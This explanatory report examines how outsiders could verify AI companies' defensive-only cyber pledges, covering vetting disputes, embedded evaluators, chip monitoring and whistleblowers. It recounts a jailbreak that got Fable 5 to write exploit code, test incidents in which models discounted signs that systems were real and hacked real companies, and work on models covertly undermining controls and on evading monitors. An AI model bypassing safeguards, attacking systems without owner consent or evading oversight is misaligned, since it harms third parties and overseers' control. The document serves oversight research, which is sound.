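OpenAI wrote in April that it wanted clear, objective criteria and did not think it appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Some researchers' experience in August did not match this well. In a thread on its user forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), several people reported losing access around 19 August. Support staff told one of them, who had had access for more than a month, to apply again, and the new check found the account ineligible.

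OpenAI has confirmed the core of this on its help pages. It says it corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts, and it apologises for "our error". It doesn't say how many accounts were affected. Their holders may reapply under the current rules, but approval isn't guaranteed and the programme allows no appeals.

The explanation doesn't make clear what went wrong. The original check may have approved people who didn't qualify, giving some users weeks of access they should not have had, or the fault may have wiped out valid approvals. Since support staff won't explain individual results, neither the researchers nor anyone else can tell which happened.

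### The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The largest dispute over vetting began with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on 9 June 2026 with strong safeguards against cyber misuse. The same day, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model but had fewer safeguards, to Glasswing partners only.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon reported a jailbreak, a way to get a model to do something its safeguards should block. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials and then with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials.

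The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. That evening Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality at such short notice, so it cut off everyone, including the vetted defenders who used Mythos 5.

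#### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets officials tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

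Lawyers at Mayer Brown found a factual basis for that risk in the models' reported abilities, but they called it unprecedented to use the second provision against every foreign person in the world. The department had also held in three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it didn't already have that power.

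Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible government answer, that using a model might amount to obtaining the technology because a foreign laboratory can train its own model on the replies. The essay finds this unconvincing because the same regulations exempt finished programs from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them. On 23 June, a customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

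#### What Amazon had found

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight models it asked to write the exploit could do so, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the researchers' technique gave access to routine defensive work that the safeguards blocked only as a precaution.

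Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. But Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request and also thought the government had overreacted. Moussouris reports in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted.

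Moussouris mainly argues that defenders spend their days finding bugs, fixing them and testing the fixes. Testing a fix means trying the attack it should stop, so a model that can't write that attack is worse at defence. Moussouris had served on the American team that renegotiated the "intrusion software" rules and saw the same mistake in both cases.

Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organised a letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. It had over 40 signatures by the first Sunday and nearly 150 soon afterwards, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. In the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (2026), the signatories argue that checking code for weaknesses is necessary for writing secure code and should not count as an offensive capability. They also ask that any rules rest on scientific tests, come from a democratic process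 and give companies time to fix problems.

Their experience gives their view some weight, but Moussouris noted that colleagues who signed had not yet read Amazon's paper. Amazon would not discuss the paper. The evidence favours Anthropic on the narrow question of whether Fable 5 had shown an unusual ability to attack, though much of that evidence comes from tests Anthropic ran itself.

#### The government's case

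Officials objected to Anthropic's conduct as well as to the jailbreak. One told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that the company had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the government would never have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic's side replied that the government had approved the release and that the company had not refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak.

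The other complaint was about vetting. Weeks earlier, the administration had learned that a foreign organisation with access to Mythos had what it considered direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the lab had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that this case and the 50 or so extra members had damaged trust, and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

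This complaint is stronger than the one about the jailbreak, because a Glasswing member could use the model with few safeguards and didn't need a jailbreak. But it doesn't explain why the order covered Fable 5. Gizmodo points out that Lutnick's letter did not mention cybersecurity. Senator Mark Warner, quoted in CyberScoop, questioned whether national security was the real motive, given the administration's open hostility to Anthropic. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military uses of its models.

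#### How it ended

On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

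Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and replies. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. One criterion is how much a jailbreak adds to what users can already do with existing tools, which was the main point in dispute in June.

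Moussouris was only partly satisfied. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that the classifier now sends routine defensive work to a weaker model, and that most organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos. In effect, Anthropic made Fable 5 acceptable by blocking more innocent users, because it could not distinguish them from attackers by their requests.

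### Identity, consent and logs as evidence of purpose

An outsider who checks a user's identity mainly learns whom to hold responsible. Identity is weak evidence of purpose, because people can give their real names and still lie about their plans. The company that Conti paid was apparently genuine. Officials and Anthropic knew which telecommunications company had access to Mythos, but they still had to decide whether to trust it.

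The owner's consent is better evidence when someone attacks a live system, because the owner can confirm or deny giving it. But researchers generally don't need permission to search a copy of an open-source program for flaws on their own computers. Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code, so no signed agreement could have settled whether the model's answers were defensive.

Logs fill part of that gap because they show what the user did next. A researcher who finds a flaw, tests a patch and writes to the maker leaves a different trail from one who tries the exploit on strangers' servers. The AI company keeps the logs, so the user can't edit them, whereas a red team could edit its own. But the user can copy an exploit out of the model and run it elsewhere, where the company doesn't log it.

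Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues for giving defenders wide access and relying on monitoring, because attackers are unlikely to depend on a service where dedicated teams watch for and block them. He is probably right that monitoring deters some attackers. But that deterrence also makes clean logs weak evidence about attackers in general, who can download other models and run them unobserved.

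Few outsiders can see any of these records. Both companies could publish how many applicants they refuse, how many users they remove, and why, without naming anyone. An auditor could also choose approved accounts at random, list the live systems each one attacked, and ask the owners whether they had agreed. An attack without the owner's agreement would break the rules, whatever the user's motive. This check would not cover exploits that users write and test only on their own machines, because there would be no other owner to ask.

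## Outside assessors and technical monitoring inside AI companies

AI companies keep detailed records of what their models do, but few outsiders see them. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let small teams of outside evaluators work on their premises with access to some of these records.

### Seven kinds of evidence

Suppose an AI company makes a pledge like the pump laboratory's. It trains a model to find software flaws, promises to use it only to get them fixed, and accepts an embedded assessor. The assessor could ask for the following kinds of evidence.

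| Evidence | What it could reveal | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Project lists | Activity and stated purpose, including who asked for the work and who pays | Projects that nobody listed |
| Agent logs, which record what a model did while working on its own | Activity, such as which systems it attacked and when | Why someone gave it the task |
| Training data and rewards | Activity, and some evidence of purpose from the skills the company chose to teach | Whether defenders or attackers will use those skills |
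| Evaluation results | Result, meaning what the finished model can do | What anyone has done with it |
| Computing use | The scale and timing of activity | What the computers were working on |
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Result, including abilities that the company did not test | Purpose |
| Staff | Purpose, if they heard managers discuss it | Anything they don't know or are afraid to say |

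The rewards used in training may be the most informative technical record. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A company could reward its model for writing a patch that stops an attack, or for taking control of a computer. A defender may have reason to reward both, but a reward for staying hidden on the computer for weeks would be harder to explain as defensive research.

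Agent logs are better for checking a promise about activity. The assessor could use them to list the systems that the company's models attacked, then ask each owner for proof that they had authorized the attack, as owners do for a red team. But someone could copy the model and run it where nobody keeps logs, so the assessor would also want to know who can copy the weights.

An assessor with a model's weights can repeat the company's tests instead of trusting its results, as Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, pointed out in October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). She added that a weaker model with good software tools around it can outperform a stronger one. A model that looks harmless on its own could therefore be much more capable inside an attack system that the assessor never sees.

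### METR's team at Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every leading AI company to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. The evaluators would report incidents and check whether a company keeps to its "safety practices and commitments" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this regardless of what other companies did.

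The first team came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious users. The evaluators can examine this material and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices using company equipment, and EconoTimes reports that their access resembles that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

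Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in categories agreed beforehand. Anthropic decides whether a passage belongs in one of those categories.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first report from the arrangement, assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic exercised its right to remove material, taking out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

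METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had needed far less redaction. For that pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Apart from redactions disclosed in the report, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The comparison is rough because the subjects differ, but closer access may give an assessor more that it cannot publish. The problem would be at least as bad for a defensive-only pledge, since the most telling evidence might be an exploit for an unfixed flaw.

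METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but says they had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold.

Gyges doubts that METR can check Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

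The last of these objections is the most serious for a pledge, because METR could lose its access just when it found a broken promise. Anthropic compares the arrangement with bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee, but those examiners are backed by a government. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially. By 15 December, it aims to suggest ways for governments to help with evaluators' funding, access and independence, according to EconoTimes.

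### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

Sam Altman also promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced narrower agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it sees or does |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some staff |
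| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Versions of the model saved during training, records of its attempts, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | Problems that arise during training | The inner workings of models |

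METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed that METR will test OpenAI's monitoring systems. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that a team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months.

All four may publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already asked in September for time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is sensible for a software flaw that attackers could use, but harder to justify for a finding that a company has broken a pledge.

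*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. A stricter rule applies to conversations with staff. Apollo can publish what an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

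Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail about money. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, takes no payment from OpenAI for this work, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI also approves the people Transluce sends. They have six weeks from early December and can ask for more access. OpenAI may refuse, but Transluce will publish the requests and refusals. Transluce can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. This would be a serious gap in checking a defensive-only pledge, because a company could do offensive work with a model it never intended to release.

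The full Transluce report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes over access and redactions. The committee will see findings that the public can't. It sits above OpenAI's management but isn't independent of the organisation.

Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, and it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but readers would have reason to be cautious if Goodfire alone judged whether OpenAI had kept a promise.

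Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz thinks the pilots are still worth welcoming because the assessors are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to admit them.

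### Why alignment tests don't check a defensive pledge

None of these arrangements is designed to check a defensive-only commitment. The OpenAI pilots mostly test for misalignment, which means behaviour that a model's developers did not intend. A model could therefore pass even if it broke into a foreign ministry on its developer's orders.

The assessors may still come across relevant evidence. Apollo will test, among other claims, that models have not tried to undermine OpenAI's controls during internal use. Someone reading records of that use could notice a model attacking a real network. Whether Apollo could then investigate and publish the finding would depend on the scope of its assessment and on OpenAI's redactions.

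Amodei's proposal covers a company's commitments in general, so it could include a defensive-only pledge. But the pledge would have to be testable. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone can cleanly confirm or refute. A promise to use models "for defence" is similarly hard to confirm or refute. It would be much easier to check the logs against a promise that no model will enter a system without its owner's written permission.

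### Plans for monitoring AI chips

Assessors depend on the company for access, and a government running a secret project might not grant any. Two studies therefore examine how rival countries could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. The methods in both rely heavily on the specialised chips used to train and run large models.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the problem into checking that declared work is what the developer says it is, and checking that there is no undeclared work. It proposes six largely independent layers of verification.

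| Layer | What it could detect | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | Code and data that don't match the declared work | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that one side may not trust |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Exchanges of data that don't fit the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | Computing that the declared work does not explain | Small violations can hide in the margin of error |
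| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that an employee knows about | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Hidden data centres, among other things | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

Each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. The three technical layers are far from fully developed, and a determined country could probably evade them until engineers have done much more work. The three layers that rely on people could start sooner, but it is unclear how well they would work.

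*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors might rule out a large training run. The inspectors first count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. Alternatively, a chip's response times to servers around the world could show roughly where it is, but someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location. The operator then keeps a register of what the chips do. Inspectors rerun part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, and the operator has to show that too little unexplained chip time remains for a forbidden run.

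Another method limits how much data can enter or leave a group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still answer users' questions, but it couldn't exchange enough data with other groups to help train a large model efficiently. When inspectors test a finished model, protected areas inside chips could show that it is the same model the developer uses.

Most of these methods also need years of research. Developers are learning to spread training across many sites, and better algorithms reduce the computing power a given model needs, so a limit that works today may later miss dangerous models. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about whistleblower programmes and interviews, which they expect to be effective and say have strong precedents.

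### What computing records say about purpose

Chip records can reveal a large training run. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 10,000 × 24 × 90 = 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for 20 million of those hours, 1.6 million remain, which is too few for a secret run that needed 10 million.

Assessors can learn very little from the same records about whether the work was defensive. Two companies might each use 10 million chip-hours to train a model on software, and their power meters could show the same pattern even if one company rewarded its model for patches and the other for break-ins.

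Using the finished model takes far less computing. The fastest run in which GPT-6.2 Astra took over the UK institute's hardest test network cost about $50, or about 17 chip-hours at an assumed price of $3 each. A 1% error in the data centre's accounts would be 216,000 chip-hours, enough for almost 13,000 such attacks.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges this limit. It focuses on activities that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on other people's computers. One of its examples is a rule against large models specialised for military purposes, which inspectors might check by looking for weapons data in the training material. But it notes that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications.

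Monitoring the code and data on the chips would reveal more than measuring their power use, and might detect even small-scale use of a powerful model. An inspector could then see that the model had written an exploit, but would still have to find out why someone wanted it. Computing records would be more useful for verifying a pledge about activity, such as a promise not to train any large model specifically for hacking.

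### Employees as witnesses

Employees may know things that logs don't record, such as who a project's real customer is. Ken Alibek's evidence about the Soviet vaccine work was valuable for this reason. Evaluators already question staff at AI companies. In its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR drew on interviews with key employees as well as internal documents and written answers. Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

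At OpenAI, Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people and can seek an official statement about things they learn informally. This arrangement protects secrets and may make approved employees more comfortable, but it is a poor channel for a whistleblower, who may not want the company to know about the conversation.

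OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets staff report concerns in good faith to public authorities, including regulators and Congress, without telling the company first. But it also lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct, and it doesn't name outside evaluators among the protected recipients. The policy would therefore protect an engineer who told a regulator that a supposedly defensive project had become offensive, but the engineer might be breaking the rules by telling an outside evaluator such as METR without permission.

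The regulator might also have no power to act, because breaking a voluntary pledge is not necessarily illegal. A company could make a breach easier to report by writing the pledge into its own rules. Under OpenAI's policy, intentional violations of its AI safety policies already count as misconduct, and the company aims to give anyone who reports misconduct an update within 30 days. For broader concerns about AI safety, its compliance staff make sure that the right decision-makers have enough information, but this is not a formal investigation under the policy.

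People who report concerns inside a company can face retaliation. AIWI, which publishes advice for people in the AI industry considering raising concerns, cites research finding that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. This doesn't prove that internal reporting is riskier than external reporting, because the figure could simply reflect that about 90% of whistleblowers report internally.

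### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

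The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and responded that talking to METR was part of the job. The three said in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher could tell an evaluator something important about safety and, in the same message, disclose information that the company had forbidden staff to share. To judge the case, an outsider would need to know what the researchers sent, what permission they had, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who did the same.

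Whoever is right, the dismissals make staff a less reliable source. An employee who saw colleagues lose their jobs after a dispute about talking to METR has reason to stay silent, even about things the rules allow employees to discuss. If an assessor interviews twenty people at OpenAI and none mentions offensive work, their silence is weaker evidence that no such work is happening than it would have been before October.

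### Tests that broke into real companies

In summer 2026 AI companies disclosed that models in cybersecurity tests had got into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real, and found no attempt to hide what they did.

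OpenAI disclosed a similar incident at Black Hat, a security conference, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. One of its models had reached another company's working systems. This is apparently the attack on Hugging Face that NPR says came before Altman's promise of outside access. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a case of its own, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

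The public learned of most of these cases from the companies that built the models. UK government testers reported at least one exception, a further incident involving Claude. Outside evaluators also run such tests, so their own evaluations may contain undiscovered incidents. By 31 August, METR (2026) had made a first search of its evaluations and found no evidence that any agent had hacked a third party.

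The delay before each disclosure is harder to determine. Anthropic made its disclosures over about six weeks, but their dates don't show when each break-in happened, when someone at the company noticed it or when the victim found out. A company could publish all four dates for each incident without revealing how the model got in. An assessor could then compare them with the logs, much as outsiders compare the dates on which a laboratory finds and reports a flaw.

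Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators who tested only finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the point about timing is sound. Outsiders used to receive a model shortly before its release, when any break-in during training would already have happened.

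An assessor would also need to know who in the company was responsible for risk assessments. The Next Web reports that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July and divided the work among other teams. In August Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that the company had underestimated its models' cyber abilities. The order of events doesn't prove that they are connected. OpenAI had not said who now approves such assessments.

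These companies were testing their models, not trying to steal from anyone, so they might not have broken a pledge about purpose in any of these incidents. They would have broken a pledge never to enter a system without its owner's permission, and an assessor with complete agent logs could have established that breach without asking what anyone intended.

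## How much access is enough and what it gives away

An outsider who inspects a laboratory's records or buildings must decide how much each finding should change their conclusion. Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate this, but it requires knowing how often offensive and defensive programmes show a given feature, which nobody has measured. The numbers in the worked examples below are therefore illustrative.

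### Ten weak signs and one strong one

The outsider starts with a prior, an estimate made before looking at the evidence. Suppose the prior is a 10% chance that the programme is offensive, or odds of 1 to 9. Each finding has a likelihood ratio, which is how common that finding is in offensive programmes divided by how common it is in defensive ones. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

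Suppose inspectors start with a 10% probability that a programme is offensive. They then find ten features, such as air filters and guarded gates, each of which occurs in 90% of offensive programmes and 80% of defensive ones. Each feature has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. If the features are independent, their combined ratio is 1.125¹⁰, or about 3.25, which raises the probability to only about 27%. A single feature that occurs in 60% of offensive programmes and 1% of defensive ones, perhaps equipment for filling weapons, would raise it from 10% to about 87%.

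| What inspectors find | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the programme is offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 10% |
| Ten weak signs, all independent | 3.25 | 27% |
| Ten weak signs that always occur together | 1.125 | 11% |
| The strong sign | 60 | 87% |
| No strong sign, after a thorough search | 0.40 | 4% |

Indicators are independent if, among programmes of the same kind, a programme that has one is no more likely to have the others. Real indicators rarely are. The safety indicators on the 1993 American list, for example, tend to occur together because dangerous germs make them all necessary. If the ten always occur together, outsiders learn no more from finding all of them than from finding one.

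The way findings relate to each other can also make the evidence stronger. Plague research, grinding machines and release chambers each have innocent uses, but few defensive programmes would combine all three, as the Leningrad institute did.

The result for the strong sign depends heavily on the assumption that 1% of defensive programmes have filling equipment. If the share were 5%, because some build replica weapons for threat assessment, the probability that the programme is offensive would be 57% instead of 87%. An outsider whose prior was 50% would reach 76% on the ten weak signs, so two careful people with different priors could read the same inspection report and disagree about whether the programme is probably offensive.

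### Looking for forbidden work in three thousand records

Suppose an AI company has several million records of what its models did, and 0.1% of them describe forbidden work. An auditor would need to read 2,995 records chosen at random to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one that describes forbidden work, because the chance of drawing none is 0.999 to the power 2,995, or just under 5%. The sample size needed hardly depends on the size of the archive.

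Recognising a forbidden record is harder. The sample would contain about three of them on average. A reviewer who wrongly flagged 1% of lawful records would raise about 30 false alarms, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct. If the reviewer also missed half of the forbidden records, the chance of catching at least one would fall from 95% to 78%. To resolve the flags, the auditor would have to ask for more files and interviews, mostly about lawful work.

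Sampling can deter cheating even if it wouldn't always catch it. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes that a data centre's operator first hand over hashes of its records. The auditor then chooses records at random to examine, and can use the hashes to detect any that the operator has since changed. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If that loss is 20 times the gain, any chance of detection above 5% is enough.

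False alarms weaken this deterrent, because a cheat can dismiss a real detection as a malfunction. But if the auditor treats every malfunction as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya wants the two sides to run tests to learn which errors are typical, and to agree beforehand on how an investigation would proceed.

Reading more records cannot reveal work that was never recorded, so the completeness of the archive matters much more than the size of the sample. Suppose again that the prior is 10%, and that an offensive company has an 80% chance of keeping all its forbidden work out of the archive. A clean sample of 2,995 records then lowers the probability only to about 8%. If forbidden work always made up 0.1% of such a company's records, the same clean sample would lower it to about half a percent.

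Engineers have proposed ways to detect unrecorded computing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every data cable that leaves a data centre to hash everything that passes through. An operator could still run a secret job but would struggle to get the results out unnoticed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to take a small team of engineers a few months.

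Power meters give less conclusive evidence. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that the operator controls the chips' clock speeds, number formats and idle states, and that a meter alone cannot confirm that the declared work ran.

Neither method helps with undeclared sites, which Scher considers the hardest problem in verifying limits on AI research. About half of the new methods behind two well-known AI models needed fewer than eight high-end chips to develop, according to an estimate he cites, and an exploit may need only a laptop.

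### Why states refuse inspections

More access would bring better evidence, but it would also expose information unrelated to the pledge. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this exposure is the main obstacle to limiting weapons. They say fear of cheating cannot fully explain why arms control is rare, because a state could remove that fear by letting the other side inspect.

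In the model, two states bargain over a dispute in repeated rounds. One of them could arm, and the other watches it. Each round, the watcher either makes an offer or takes a costly action, such as war, sanctions or building up its own forces. The state that could arm decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. It can then secretly invest in weapons, though the investment may fail. The watcher may notice the investment, and is more likely to if the other state has opened itself to monitoring.

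A deal spares both sides arms spending and conflict, but the watcher needs enough access to make secret arming not worth the risk. That access must also reveal too little for the watcher to gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the deal. If reassuring the watcher takes more access than the host can safely give, no deal is possible.

If monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the host would lose nothing by accepting complete monitoring.

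Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that an innocent state never looks guilty. They say a modest rate of false alarms would not change their conclusions, but a higher rate makes a deal harder to sustain, because even a compliant state may be punished. This could matter for research if there are ten false alarms for every real find, as in the sampling example.

#### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

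Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors even though, by their account, it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The organisation responsible for concealing those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whose palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Inspectors therefore could not check the palaces without learning how he was protected.

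Iraq had reason to fear inspections because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. But a government that fears a coup may obstruct inspectors whether or not it has weapons, so the obstruction was much weaker evidence than they assumed.

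Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, where spies could see it. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspectors, and Britain objected to letting them in. In 1932 the Admiralty wrote that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Inspections might also have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

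The first US-Soviet talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, made no progress on inspections. The United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. Later talks succeeded with much narrower inspections, which became part of the INF Treaty.

The interwar case is especially persuasive because the same governments accepted limits that spies could check and rejected limits that needed inspectors. The Cold War case suggests some caution about claims that access would expose secrets, since Soviet leaders eventually concluded that their military resisted inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country's strength. A company that says it is refusing access to protect its secrets may be sincere, but it may also be avoiding embarrassment.

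#### What an inspector of defensive research could learn

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the state that allows inspection also bears the risk. If the imaginary pump laboratory shows inspectors an unpatched flaw, much of the risk falls on waterworks that had no say in the inspection. The laboratory might therefore allow too much access, or use its customers' safety as an excuse for allowing none.

This risk usually shrinks as waterworks install the patch. The laboratory could give the inspector the exploit's hash now and the exploit itself six months later, but the inspector would then learn of any misuse six months late. Delay helps even less with the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding, because organisations may need years to replace the affected methods.

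Gaps in defences can take longer to fix than software flaws. An enemy who sees test results showing that a vaccine fails against some strain of anthrax learns which strain to use, and the army may need years to develop a better vaccine. American officials raised this kind of objection to the BWC inspection protocol in 2001. Defensive programmes exist to find such gaps, so an honest laboratory may have records of more of them than a weapons laboratory.

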